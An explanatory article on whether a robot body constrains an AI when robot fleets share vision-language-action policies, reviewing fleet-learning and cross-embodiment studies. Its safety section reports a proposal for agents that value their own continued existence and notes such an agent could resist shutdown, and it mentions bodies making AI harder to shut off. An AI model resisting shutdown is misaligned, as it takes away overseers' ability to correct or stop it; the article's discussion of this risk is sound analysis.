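# Does a robot body constrain an AI when robot fleets share learning and inference?

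## What would it mean for a body to constrain an AI?

An embodied AI senses and acts on the physical world through a machine. The machine may be a humanoid robot, but more often it is a factory arm, a self-driving car or an autonomous harvester. AI researchers began to explore embodiment in the 1980s (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, *Position*, 2024), and much of the debate since then has been about whether intelligence needs a body. A narrower dispute is about how a body affects an AI that has one. Some writers hold that a body limits what an AI can do, because it is in one place, meets events one at a time and pushes no harder than its motors allow. Whether that is true of modern robots depends on how they work, since many separate robots run the same software.

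### From camera image to movement

Engineers program the movements of a conventional industrial robot. A learned robot gets its movements from a policy, a model trained on examples to turn the robot's observations and instructions into movements. Many of the examples come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task from a distance while a computer records the camera images and motor commands. The leading kind of policy today is the vision-language-action model. Developers usually build one by taking a model already trained on images and text from the web and training it further to output motor commands, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works.

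While the robot works, its policy runs in a loop. The cameras take pictures, and the robot's software adds the current joint positions and a written instruction, such as "clean up the kitchen". The model runs once on all of this and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future motor commands. The motors carry out the chunk, and the loop starts again with new pictures. Kadam and Parsa write the policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), a probability distribution over chunks given the observation at time t. The observation oₜ contains the images, the instruction and the joint positions, and the chunk Aₜ contains H commands (aₜ, aₜ₊₁ and so on). Training adjusts the model so that the recorded commands become more probable, given what the cameras showed at that moment.

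*RoboQuest* (2026), a paper on robots that search and inspect, describes a typical set-up. Its model is a version of π0.5, a policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model receives three colour images, each 224 pixels square, along with the robot's state and the task. It outputs 20 actions, which a simulated robot carries out in one second. Each action consists of 12 numbers: six that shift and turn the gripper, one that opens or closes it, three for the speed of the mobile base and two for the posture of the torso. The model generates all 240 numbers together, starting from random noise and refining them in ten steps.

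Chunks help because large policies run only a few times a second, while smooth motion takes tens of commands a second. *π0* (2024), an earlier Physical Intelligence policy, outputs 50 actions per run, enough for one second at its top control rate. The drawback is that the later actions in a chunk are based on an old image, so if a cup slips halfway through, the rest of the chunk doesn't account for it. Developers therefore often have the robot carry out only the first part of each chunk, as *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) explains. Some systems compute the next chunk while the current one is still running.

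The robot normally learns nothing in this loop. Most of these models take in only the present moment, and their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, stay the same however long the robot works. A robot that often drops plates will keep dropping them just as often unless somebody trains the model on recordings of the failures and installs the result. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *π∗0.6*. They ran a model on tasks such as making espresso and assembling boxes, labelled each attempt by its outcome, had experts step in to correct some mistakes, and retrained the model on all of this data. On some of the hardest tasks, the robots then got more than twice as much done in the same time. The improvement came from the retraining, which is separate from the work and need not happen in the same machine.

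### One model, many machines

Everyday talk of "the AI" in a robot does not distinguish the model's weights from a running copy of them. The weights are numbers, about five billion of them in the robot policy π0.7. The seven billion weights of OpenVLA, another policy, take up only 15 gigabytes, and the owner of such a file can copy it exactly to any number of machines. A running copy is one set of weights at work in a computer, receiving the observations of one robot. The body is the frame, cameras, motors and battery. A fleet is a group of robots that run the same policy or depend on the same servers. If a forklift crushes one robot in a fleet, the copy that was steering it loses its body, but the weights survive on every other machine that holds them and the other robots keep working.

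An AI's reach is what it can affect, and it has three parts. Capability is what the AI can do, presence is the number of places where it can do it at once, and influence is how much it changes. These can vary independently. Copying a towel-folding policy to a thousand more robots increases its presence but not its capability. If the policy is trained to fold shirts as well, its capability grows while its presence stays the same. One robot operating a valve in a chemical plant may have more influence than a thousand robots in separate laundries.

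A limit on an AI's reach is binding if removing it would increase that reach now. Some real limits are not binding. Suppose a robot breaks eggs because its policy misjudges the grip. Its motors limit what it can lift, but stronger motors would not stop it from breaking eggs. The binding limit is the policy's misjudgment of grip, and motor strength would start to matter only after someone fixed that.

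### The body as a safeguard

*Embodiment is Not a Hurdle to AGI*, a September 2025 essay on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk, makes the most direct case that a body constrains an AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.) The essay argues that embodiment is a safety feature that physics provides without anyone having to design it. A body narrows experience, because eyes, ears and skin admit one stream of events, in one place and one order, and this keeps a mind at a scale that people can comprehend. A body also slows action. To move a cup, a person needs nerve signals, muscle contractions and enough force to overcome the cup's inertia, and these steps always separate wanting to act from acting. An intelligence made of pure information might lack this buffer and act on a far larger scale,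 almost at once. The essay warns that engineers are accidentally removing these limits each time they make a model smaller, cheaper and less dependent on particular hardware.

The essay is explicitly a thought experiment and contains no measurements. Its argument about experience relies on machine consciousness, which nobody has established. Its argument about action is easier to test against real machines. The essay treats embodiment as a matter of degree and does not propose confining AGI to a single humanoid body. Models that run on phones, cars and factory robots are near one end of its scale. Models spread across networks, with no single physical point of control, are further along. A fleet of robots whose common model runs on remote servers fits both descriptions, so it is not obvious where it belongs on the scale.

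Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont who helped pioneer "xenobots", robots built from living cells, also thinks AI is safer with a body, but for a different reason. In the futures magazine FARSIGHT, he argues that an AI with no body has no "skin in the game". He says that it bluffs well and reaches wrong conclusions, and that a machine that doesn't know it could be harmed is dangerous. He adds that an AI cannot understand cause and effect very well until it can push against the world and have it push back.

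The LessWrong view is that a body limits what an AI can do, while Bongard's is that it changes what the AI would choose to do. For Bongard's argument to hold, the body must be fragile, the AI must lose something when the body breaks, and that loss must affect the AI's decisions. If the weights are on a server and a broken arm can be replaced within days, it is hard to say what the AI has at stake.

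Paolo and colleagues reach a related conclusion by considering alignment, the problem of getting an AI to act in accordance with human values. They want agents that learn by constant interaction with the world and prioritize their own continued existence and their ties with people. They expect that adjusting such an agent's goals, much as people do with children and pets, would be a more natural way to correct it than editing huge sets of training data. They concede that such agents would still need oversight. But an agent that values its own continued existence has a reason to resist shutdown. The proposal also isn't specific to robots, because their definition of embodiment is wide enough to include a network router that adapts to its traffic.

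Others think a body adds to the danger. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Embodied AI* of physical harm, and Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson suggest that a body may make an AI much harder to shut off.

### The argument in seven premises

People who say that a body constrains an AI rarely lay the argument out in steps. Written out in full, it needs seven premises:

1. **A robot learns only from what happens to it.** A fall teaches the machine that fell and no other.
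2. **Its skill belongs to its body.** What an arm has learned to do with two fingers is of no use to a hand with five.
3. **Experience arrives no faster than real time.** An hour of practice takes an hour.
4. **It thinks with the computer it carries.** The space, cooling and battery inside the body therefore cap the size of the model.
5. **Once built, it stays as it is, and it fails alone.** Nobody alters it from a distance, and a fault in one robot is a fault in one robot.
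6. **It acts in one place, at the speed and strength of its machinery.**
7. **It influences the world only through that body.** Take away the robot and the AI can do nothing.

Any of these could be false while the others hold, and the following sections test each in turn. The conclusion can also be partly true. Where a robot's experience comes from, whether its skill transfers, how fast it can practise and how large a model it can run all affect its capability. Confinement to one place limits its presence, and the strength of its motors and the lack of any other outlet limit its influence. A robot might draw on the experience of ten thousand others and still lift only what its own motors can lift. The idea that a robot fails alone concerns how much goes wrong at once when the AI does something badly.

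### Why the argument fits an animal better

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, explained why an animal and a copied model differ in this respect in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, whose abstract appears in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), and more fully in a talk at MIT that November. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes digital computers as keeping software separate from hardware. This takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but it allows the same model to run on physically different machines. The alternative is to imitate biology with low-power analogue hardware that learns to exploit the quirks of its own circuits. What one such device learns is of no direct use to any other. When the hardware dies, the knowledge dies too, so Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal. A younger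 device can acquire the knowledge only by learning to mimic the older one's outputs, which is slow and difficult.

Digital copies have a much quicker way. Let n copies start from the same weights w and work through different data, so that copy i arrives at a change Δwᵢ. Averaging the changes gives new weights for everybody:

w′ = w + (Δw₁ + Δw₂ + … + Δwₙ) / n

Every copy that loads w′ gains some of what all the others learned, without having seen their data. The copies must start out identical, so that the millionth number in one plays the same role as the millionth number in another. No two brains match up in this way. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025, Hinton said that such copies are millions of times better than people at sharing information.

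That figure is loose, and Hinton offers it to explain why chatbots know so much. Chatbots learn mostly from text that already exists in bulk, whereas someone or something has to move a robot to find out what happens when it moves. Hinton does not seem to regard this as a handicap. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports that he said digital models could learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world. In his terms, a robot is a mixed case because its gears wear out like an animal's joints, but its policy is digital and can outlast any number of bodies if someone keeps the file.

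How much the policy depends on the body is a separate question. Hoffmann and Patni (2025) argue in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* that today's AI-powered robots are only "weakly embodied". Their standard comes from an older school of robotics, which held that behaviour arises from the controller, the body and the surroundings together. The body can do work that a brain would otherwise have to do. Some mechanical walkers, for example, have no motors, sensors or controller, and walk because of the way their legs swing. In a housefly's eye, the facets sit closer together towards the front. This spacing compensates for objects at the side moving past faster in flight, so the same simple motion-detecting circuit can serve the whole eye.

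Hoffmann and Patni go through a checklist of such principles and find little sign of them in robots that run large models. The behaviour comes from the model, the bodies are mostly standard arms with two-finger grippers, the cameras are ordinary colour ones, and a single loop connects sensors to motors. They also object that the robots learn passively, and cite a 1963 experiment in which one kitten in each pair walked around an arena while its movements drove a trolley carrying the other. Only the kittens that had walked could later guide their own movements by sight. A robot that learns from teleoperation is closer to the kitten on the trolley, although it does get a record of the motor commands.

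Some of Hoffmann and Patni's description has dated, since the systems they reviewed came out between 2022 and 2024. They complain of control loops that run 3 to 10 times a second, whereas Kadam and Parsa list GR00T N1, NVIDIA's model for humanoids, at 120 actions a second. The policy that Amin and colleagues trained also learned partly from its own attempts. But most systems still use the same basic arrangement, in which a large general model takes in images and outputs a short list of numbers. Hoffmann and Patni criticise engineers for treating the body as an uninteresting periphery, to standardise or hide from the model, and they expect this to hold robotics back. They also doubt how much very different robots can gain from one shared model. This treatment of the body also affects how far it can constrain an AI, because the less a policy uses its particular body, the less that body can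 limit it and the easier it should be to move the policy to another.

An animal's learning and thinking are tied to its own body. A dog learns from its own experience, and its skills are in a nervous system that developed with its body. It cannot practise faster than it can run, and it thinks with its own brain. Nobody can revise its skills overnight, and an injury to one dog does not disable another. People are a partial exception, because language lets them warn each other about accidents and gives some people influence far beyond their physical reach. But they can only pass on a description of a skill, and the listener still has to practise.

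In a dog, the counterparts of the weights, the running copy and the body are one organism, and most of the seven premises follow from that. Engineers chose to connect these as separate parts in a robot, so most of the premises depend on people's decisions: whether the operator collects the recordings, where the computer is, who may install new weights, and how many bodies the manufacturer builds.

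## How does one robot's experience become every robot's skill?

A robot's weights stay fixed while it works, so it learns nothing from a fall until somebody retrains the model. The retraining takes place on a server, which can use recordings from any number of robots, and every robot that loads the new weights benefits. Researchers have done this, called fleet learning, with robot arms for a decade, and in 2026 three studies did it with large vision-language-action models. Their results contradict the first premise, that a robot learns only from what happens to it, but they also show that sharing what one robot has learned takes more than copying weights.

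### From one attempt to new weights everywhere

Every robot in the fleet runs the current policy and records its camera images, joint positions and motor commands. An episode is the record of one attempt at a task, from the start until success, failure or a time limit. When an episode ends, the robot uploads it, and a person or an automatic check labels it as a success or a failure. A central learner, a training program on a group of servers, adds the episode to a shared store. The learner repeatedly draws batches of examples from the store, adjusts one set of weights and sends the new weights to all the robots, which then record the next episodes.

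In *SOP* (scalable online post-training, 2026), Pan, Feng and colleagues describe a system in which the robots keep working while the learner trains. The learner publishes new weights every 25 training steps, and each robot loads them between episodes, so the policy never changes halfway through a recorded attempt. This training changes only part of the model, so the file sent to the robots is about 780 megabytes. Every task gets an equal share of each training batch. Within a task, new recordings make up between 20% and 80% of the examples, and older human demonstrations make up the rest. The share of new recordings rises when the model's errors on them are large.

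A fleet can learn from one robot's experience quickly. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical delay of 41 seconds between the end of an episode and its arrival at the learner, and 38 seconds between the release of new weights and their arrival at a robot. One robot's mistake can therefore start to affect all the others within minutes, but only slightly, because one episode is a tiny part of the learner's training data. A noticeable change in skill takes hundreds or thousands of episodes.

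This differs a little from Hinton's scheme of averaging the changes made by many copies. The robots in these fleets send recordings to one central copy, which does all the learning. The outcome is similar, since each robot gets a policy that reflects events it never recorded.

### Early fleets of robot arms

This loop is older than today's robot models. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), between 6 and 14 robot arms at Google made about 800,000 attempts to pick household and office items out of bins over two months. The arms started with random movements, which succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, and the researchers updated the shared network four times along the way. One automatic test counted a grasp as successful if the gripper's fingers had not closed fully. People only replaced the objects and switched the system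 on.

Two years later, *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) pooled 580,000 grasps from seven arms, collected in about 800 robot-hours over four months. Staff changed the objects every four hours during the working day and left the arms to practise alone at night and at weekends. A network trained on this data picked up unfamiliar objects in 87% of attempts. The researchers then let the arms make another 28,000 attempts with the latest policy while training continued, which added about 5% more data. Success rose to 96%, cutting failures by more than two thirds. The researchers suggest that the new attempts exposed cases where the network overestimated the chance of success, so that training could correct them.

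These projects showed that several robots can train one policy. But they covered a single skill that takes seconds, and the 2018 test used the same seven arms that had collected the data. That leaves open whether a robot can learn a skill from a fleet it hasn't contributed any data to.

### Learning from 96 robots

Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, tested exactly this in October 2026. They come from Tsinghua University, the robot maker AGIBOT and the computing company Infinigence AI, and they call their approach Collective Experience Learning. They first trained a policy with human help and then tried to improve it using only what the robots did themselves. The quantity they set out to raise is

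J(θ) = E[y(τ)]

Here θ stands for the policy's weights and τ for an episode that the policy produces. The label y(τ) is 1 if the episode ends in success and 0 if it doesn't, even if the robot came close. E means the average over all the episodes the policy might produce, so J(θ) is the chance that the robot completes the task.

Such a label contains very little information. An episode of packing a phone into its box runs to about 3,500 recorded time steps, and a 0 at the end doesn't reveal which of them went wrong or what the robot should have done instead. The researchers' answer is to look for the missing advice in other robots' successes. Their algorithm, failure-guided experience retrieval fine-tuning, has four steps:

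1. **Store the successes.** Every successful episode goes into a shared store, which drops the oldest recordings as new ones arrive. The model never imitates the actions in a failed episode.
2. **Cut a clip from each failure.** The clip covers up to three seconds and stops a third of a second before the recording ends, because the last frames may show only the aftermath.
3. **Find successes that look similar.** The model's vision component converts each frame into numbers that describe the rough layout of the scene, and the program adds the positions of the robot's joints. It then searches every stored success for the stretch that best matches the clip, allowing that stretch to last up to twice as long. It keeps the ten best matches and adds a second of recording before and after each.
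4. **Train on those stretches more often.** Each action chunk in the store has a priority, and the learner picks chunks in proportion to their priorities. It then trains the policy to reproduce the commands in them, just as it would with a human demonstration.

After each failure that finds a match, the priority wᵢ of chunk i changes as follows:

wᵢ ← 0.88 wᵢ + fᵢ

The term fᵢ is the fraction of the chunk that lies inside a retrieved stretch. A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. If the search after a failure retrieves the whole chunk, its priority rises to 1.44. If the search retrieves none of it, its priority drops to 0.44. The retrieved chunk is then more than three times as likely as the other to appear in training. Multiplying by 0.88 reduces the influence of old failures, so training focuses on the robots' current mistakes.

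In one example, a robot trying to put the lid on a phone box repeatedly adjusts the angle and lets the lid topple. The search finds recordings in which the lid went on properly. These can come from any robot in the fleet, so a failure on one robot can be used to find successes on another, and the whole fleet learns from them.

Yu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the method. Imitating one's own successes should help because it makes the actions that led to success more probable. To show why some successes should count for more, they model a task as a series of stages, all of which the robot must complete. If stage k fails with probability φₖ, the chance of finishing is the product of all the (1 − φₖ), and the benefit of training on a success from stage k is proportional to φₖ². A successful example from a stage that fails 20% of the time is worth 16 times as much as one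 from a stage that fails 5% of the time. The proof covers one small update and assumes fresh data and stages that don't affect one another. Real training involves thousands of updates on partly outdated recordings, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

### What the fleet learned

The robots were two-armed AGIBOT G2s. Each of the five tasks had its own policy, which started from π0 and went through three rounds of training. In the first round, the policy imitated human demonstrations. In the second, people watched the robots work, took over when a robot was about to fail, and trained the policy on these corrections. The third round was the fleet learning described above. Yu and colleagues tested each policy 120 times, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. They also had six people each attempt every task 20 times by teleoperation.

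| Task | After imitation | After human corrections | After fleet learning | Robots in the largest fleet | People by teleoperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16 | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 16 | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 16 | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 32 | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 96 | 75.0% |
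| Mean | 36.3% | 81.0% | 97.3% | | 80.7% |

The two test robots provide the most direct evidence on the first premise, that a robot learns only from what happens to it. Neither had dropped a lid in training, yet each packed the phone correctly in 59 of 60 attempts, using a policy that had learned from lids dropped by 96 other robots. These results are hard to reconcile with the premise.

Most of the benefit of fleet learning came in tasks with a delicate step, such as pushing a charger into a power strip. In flower arranging, human corrections had already brought the robots to 118 successes out of 120, and fleet learning added one more. The comparison with people also needs some care, because steering a robot from a distance is awkward and operators' results varied widely. On phone packing, the weakest operator succeeded 5 times out of 20, and the two best succeeded 19 times each.

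Yu and colleagues also compared their method with two others that started from the same policies. An adapted version of Amin and colleagues' method, which also learns from labelled outcomes and corrections, averaged 85.8%, and a method that trained on a single robot averaged 85.0%. Both had far less practice than the fleet. On phone packing, the single robot completed about 40 episodes and the adapted method used 458 new ones, while the 96-robot run produced 9,834. The comparison shows that the retrieval method with a large fleet beats the other methods with little practice, but it can't show that the retrieval method would win if all three had the same data.

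### When sharing makes a policy worse

Training with a small fleet often made a policy worse. The phone-packing policy succeeded in 79.2% of attempts before fleet learning, but in only 50.8% after training with four robots and 70.8% with eight. Its success rate rose to 86.7% with 16 robots, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. The last increase, from six failures in 120 attempts to two, could be due to chance, but the overall trend is too large for that.

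The number of robots needed varied with the task. The success rate for charging a phone fell from 60.0% to 40.0% with two robots but reached 90.0% with four. Stool assembly got worse with eight robots and better with 16. Yu and colleagues suspect that a small fleet doesn't produce enough varied successes to match the different ways the policy fails. The search would then return poor matches, and the policy would train on them anyway.

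Results from the correction round were more extreme. When the researchers collected human corrections on only one robot, success at stool assembly fell from 63.3% to 1.7%, and success at phone charging fell from 15.8% to 0.8%. They suggest that the policy adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. They tested the policy only on other robots, so it may have worked much better on the robot where it was trained.

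The first premise is therefore partly true. Weights can be copied exactly, but a policy trained on one robot's experience can be nearly useless on another robot of the same model, because arms differ slightly in their calibration and tables and cameras are never in quite the same place. What one robot learns becomes useful to the whole fleet when the training data contain enough of these differences for the policy to learn what the robots have in common.

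The test can't show how much of the improvement came from variety, because larger fleets had more experience as well as more varied experience. Yu and colleagues fixed the collection time per robot, so a fleet of 96 supplied about six times as much data as a fleet of 16. Running 16 robots for six times as long would have helped separate the two effects. If those 16 robots had also reached 98%, the number of bodies would matter mainly because it saves time.

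Pan and colleagues' experiment has the same problem on a smaller scale. They trained a shelf-restocking policy for 180 minutes with one, two or four robots, and the final success rates were 80.5%, 88.7% and 92.5%. According to AGIBOT's web article on *SOP* (2026), the fleets sent the same total amount of data, which would have isolated the effect of variety. The paper mentions only the equal time limit, and in the same time four robots would normally collect about four times as much data as one.

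In Pan and colleagues' tests, one robot took 173.6 minutes to reach 80% success, two took 126.5 minutes and four took 71.7 minutes. Multiplied by the number of robots, that is 174, 253 and 287 robot-minutes, so the larger fleets reached 80% sooner but used more practice in total. If variety were the main advantage of a larger fleet, they should have needed less. The central learner may have been unable to learn from four robots' data as efficiently as from one robot's. Pan and colleagues call the scaling "near-linear", but four times as many robots gave only a 2.4-fold speed-up.

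### How sensitive the method is

Whether pooled recordings improve a policy depends partly on how the learner uses them. In Yu and colleagues' test of phone packing with 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7%. When they switched off the search and trained on all successes equally, the policy reached only 64.2%, 15 points below where it started. This drop conflicts with the mathematical argument, which predicts at least a small improvement from plain imitation of successes. The argument's assumptions of fresh data and a single small update evidently matter. Keeping the search but leaving out the extra second before and after each match was worse still, at 57.5%. A policy seems to need training data on how a robot gets into a good position and what it does afterwards, as well as on the critical moment.

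How often the robots received new weights also affected their success. Updating every 500 training steps worked best. Waiting 1,500 steps lowered success to 80.0%, presumably because the robots spent longer practising with an outdated policy. Updating every 100 steps lowered it to 75.0%. The researchers suggest that the robots then had too little time to gather experience with each version of the policy before the next one replaced it. At least with this method, linking the robots more tightly isn't always better.

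Changing how fast old priorities fade also had a large effect. Lowering the factor from 0.88 to 0.80 reduced the success rate to 70.8%, and raising it to 0.95 gave 82.5%. Several of these variants performed worse than the starting policy. An operator who copied the method but chose the settings badly could spend a day making every robot in the fleet worse.

### One policy for several jobs

Each policy in Yu and colleagues' study does one task, and all the robots in a training run practise that task. Robots in a general-purpose fleet would do different tasks, with one making tea while another fills a freezer. In May 2026, Wang and colleagues trained a single policy on a fleet of this kind. Their 16 AGIBOT G1 robots worked on eight tasks, four of which were kinds of grocery restocking. The other four took three to five minutes each and were brewing Gongfu tea, mixing a cocktail, making fruit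 juice and packing shoes.

Wang and colleagues also made more use of failures than Yu and colleagues, whose method uses them only to help select successes. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the outcomes of its actions, good or bad. According to AGIBOT's web article on *Learning while Deploying* (2026), this is attractive for long tasks because failed attempts, partial progress and recoveries all contain useful information. A failure late in tea making, for example, may result from a poor grasp much earlier.

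To trace outcomes back to their causes, Wang and colleagues trained a second network, called a critic. It estimates Q(s, a), which is roughly the chance that the task will end well if the robot carries out action chunk a in situation s. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γᴴ V(s′)

The reward r is 1 if the robot finishes the task during the chunk (slightly less if it finishes near the chunk's end) and 0 otherwise. The situation after the chunk is s′, and V(s′) measures how promising it is. γ is slightly below 1, and H is the number of commands in the chunk, so success counts for a little more if it comes sooner. A chunk that leads to a promising situation gets a high value, and so does the chunk before it, so the final result gradually spreads back to the start of the episode.

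The choice of V matters because fleet data are mixed. Suppose nine out of ten recorded actions in a situation led nowhere and one led to success. An average would make the situation look hopeless, although a good way forward exists. The network therefore learns the whole distribution of values for the recorded actions and takes a point towards its upper end. During the live stage, this point is near the 90th percentile when the distribution is narrow and lower when it is spread out. This method raised the average score on the four long tasks to 0.91, from 0.78 with a more conventional single-number estimate.

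The second part of the method turns the critic's opinion into better movements. The new policy should approximate

π*(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

where π₀ is the policy that people trained by demonstration. Chunks with a high Q become more probable, but a chunk that π₀ would almost never produce remains rare. A larger λ keeps the new policy closer to the old one. The practical difficulty is that these models build a chunk out of random noise in several steps, and correcting all the steps at once tends to make training unstable. Wang and colleagues calculate how the finished chunk should change to raise Q, then convert this into a separate small correction for each step.

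The policy trained only on demonstrations had an average score of 0.76. Reinforcement learning on old recordings raised this to 0.88, and four hours of work by the fleet raised it to 0.95. The gain from the fleet's work was larger on the long tasks, where the average rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Those four hours added about 60 robot-hours of data to the 652.5 hours the researchers already had.

The 0.95 that the paper calls a success rate includes partial credit. For restocking, each attempt either succeeded or failed. For the long tasks, trained evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points and averaged the scores. A robot can score 0.91 on this scale and still make a mistake in many of its attempts. If each of six steps had an independent 91% chance of success, only 57% of attempts would succeed at every step.

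In January 2026, Pan and colleagues trained one policy for several jobs. They assigned four robots to restocking, three to folding laundry and three to assembling boxes. After three hours of practice with human corrections, the shared policy succeeded in 94% of attempts at restocking, 96% at folding laundry and 98% at assembling boxes. They also ran laundry folding and box assembly for more than 36 hours and saw no decline in performance.

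One of their side experiments helps explain why working robots are such a good source of data. A policy trained on half of their demonstrations succeeded at about 57% of restocking attempts. Adding 80 more hours of demonstrations raised this only to 61%. Three hours of the robots' own attempts, with people stepping in to correct them, raised it to 80%. A competent person rarely gets into the awkward positions that a mediocre robot policy does, so demonstrations rarely include them. The extra 5% of grasps in the 2018 experiment probably helped so much for the same reason.

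These two studies show that robots with different jobs can share a policy without interfering with one another's work, but they don't establish that training on one job improves performance on another. Neither study compared its final policy with specialist policies trained in the same way on the same data, so a robot that makes tea may have gained little from the ones that filled the freezer.

### The people in the loop

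Yu and colleagues freed people from showing the robots what to do during fleet learning, but an operator still had to label every episode as a success or a failure, put the objects back for the next attempt and watch for danger. In the 96-robot run, operators labelled and reset thousands of episodes in a day, and all the robots stopped between noon and one o'clock because the operators were at lunch.

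People had also put a good deal of skilled work into the policy before fleet learning began. Besides the original demonstrations, the phone-packing data from the correction round included 978 successful episodes, and people were steering the robot in 58% of the frames. Fleet learning then raised the policy's success rate from 79% to 98%. Nobody has shown that fleet learning could have started from the 1.7% that the policy achieved after imitation alone, when the search would have had few stored successes to find.

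The other two studies relied on people even more. In both, operators could take over from a robot in trouble, and the learner trained on what they did. Wang and colleagues' 652.5 hours of earlier recordings included 337 hours of expert demonstrations and 188 hours of people deliberately exploring ways to fail. Together, these amount to almost nine hours of human-guided data for every hour the fleet collected during the live stage.

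Google's arms needed much less help in 2016 and 2018 because their task was simple. An arm could drop an object back into the bin and try again, and an automatic check could detect whether the gripper had held anything. An automatic check for a neatly folded shirt is harder to build, and a robot that has just packed a phone can't yet reliably unpack it. Pan and colleagues name automatic detection of success as a way to reduce the help robots need.

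Human work therefore still grows with the fleet. Twice as many robots need about twice as many labels and resets, but not twice as many skilled teleoperators. Commercial work might reduce the resetting, since the next box on a packing line arrives without anybody resetting the scene, but somebody would still have to notice which boxes the robots had packed badly. In the 96-robot experiment, copying the weights was easy, and the supply of labelled attempts was closer to being the main limit.

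### Beyond the test sites

All of this evidence comes from short training runs, which lasted seven or eight hours for Yu and colleagues, four for Wang and colleagues and three for Pan and colleagues. A fleet that learns for months would encounter new products, worn grippers and changes in lighting, and training on these could erode skills that the policy already had. Pan and colleagues list this kind of forgetting as an open question, along with whether their results extend to much larger fleets. Wang and colleagues note that their method doesn't explicitly take safety into account. Its reward depends only on whether the robot finishes the task, so a robot that knocks over a glass while making tea still gets the full reward if it finishes.

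The researchers also chose the tasks in advance, defined success and placed the objects within reach. A household robot would face requests that nobody had planned for, and there would often be no agreed way to judge the outcome. AGIBOT, which sells robots, supplied the machines for all three studies, and its employees helped write the papers. Independent tests at customers' sites would be stronger evidence.

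Yu and colleagues did all their training at a single site, on one model of robot. Their two test robots had never contributed any data, but they had the same arms, grippers and cameras as the robots that had. The experiment shows that experience can pass between robots with the same body. Yu and colleagues leave mixed fleets to future work.

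## Does a skill learned in one body carry over to another?

Robots with the same body can learn from one another's experience. The second premise is that a skill works only on the kind of body that learned it, so what a small arm has learned about folding shirts is useless to a large one. Researchers try to overcome this with cross-embodiment learning, which trains one policy on data from robots with different bodies. This sometimes works. In April 2026, a policy folded shirts with a pair of industrial arms although its training data contained no folding by those arms. But several other studies from 2026 found that data from other robots made a policy worse.

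### Why one command moves two robots differently

A policy outputs numbers, and their effect depends on the machine that carries them out. If one number turns a shoulder joint by ten degrees, the hand moves about 9 centimetres on a half-metre arm and about 15 centimetres on an 85-centimetre arm. One arm may also have six joints and the other seven, so the fourth number could bend an elbow on one robot and turn a wrist on the other.

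Telling a robot where its hand should go, instead of how to turn each joint, solves only part of the problem. Xie, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame*, point out that hand positions are usually measured from the robot's base, which may stand behind the table in one laboratory and beside it in another. Many datasets record the position of the flange, the plate that holds the gripper, although the position of the fingertips matters more for grasping. Even small step-by-step movements are recorded under different conventions for which direction is forward.

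Robots also differ in timing and weight. The UR5e, an industrial arm that Ai and colleagues used in their tests of π0.7, takes 20 commands a second, while their other robots take 50. A chunk of 50 commands lasts 2.5 seconds on the UR5e and one second on the others. The UR5e is also much heavier than their usual arms, so it responds differently to the same sudden change of direction.

### Ways to share one policy

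The simplest remedy is to use the same list of numbers for every robot and leave blank the places a robot doesn't need. Xie and colleagues use seven numbers per arm: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. A two-armed robot fills all 14 places, and a one-armed robot gets zeros in the last seven. In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a longer list with separate places for hand positions, joint angles, grippers and fingers. During training they switch off the places that a robot doesn't use.

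Developers can also give each robot its own input and output modules. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a model called HPT, in which a separate module for each robot translates its sensor readings into a common form that a large shared network then processes. Another model, X-VLA, uses the same network for every robot and adds a short set of learned numbers that identifies the robot. A new robot then needs only a small new part, but developers still have to train that part on data from the robot.

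A third approach is to describe movement from the hand's own point of view. Let T₀ be the hand's position and orientation at the start of a chunk and Tₖ the target k steps later. The policy outputs

T₀⁻¹ Tₖ

which is the target as seen from the hand, for example "four centimetres forward and a slight turn to the left". The location of the robot's base drops out. Xie and colleagues prefer to describe the fingertips' position as seen from the camera, so that the commands and the picture use the same coordinates. Most datasets don't record where the camera stood, so they wrote software to work it out and applied it to about 97,000 episodes from four kinds of robot.

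Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured how much the choice of format matters. They first trained a model on about 180 million recorded time steps from many robots, a stage called pretraining, and then on a few demonstrations of each task in a simulator. When movements were relative to the room, pretraining lowered average success by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. When they were relative to the hand, it raised success by 2.4 to 2.6 points, a modest gain for that much data. The best of these scores, 85.0%, came from a model that used room coordinates and had no robot pretraining.

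### Open X-Embodiment and its shortcuts

In the first large test of pooling, in 2023, researchers converted recordings from 22 robots at 21 institutions, covering 527 skills, into a common format called Open X-Embodiment. They then trained a family of policies known as RT-X on these recordings. According to *Physical AI*, one of these policies, RT-1-X, beat the original method on four of five small datasets. On large datasets it did not beat RT-1, an earlier policy trained for the specific robot. Most of the robots were arms, and Hoffmann and Patni note that the project did not study robots absent from the data.

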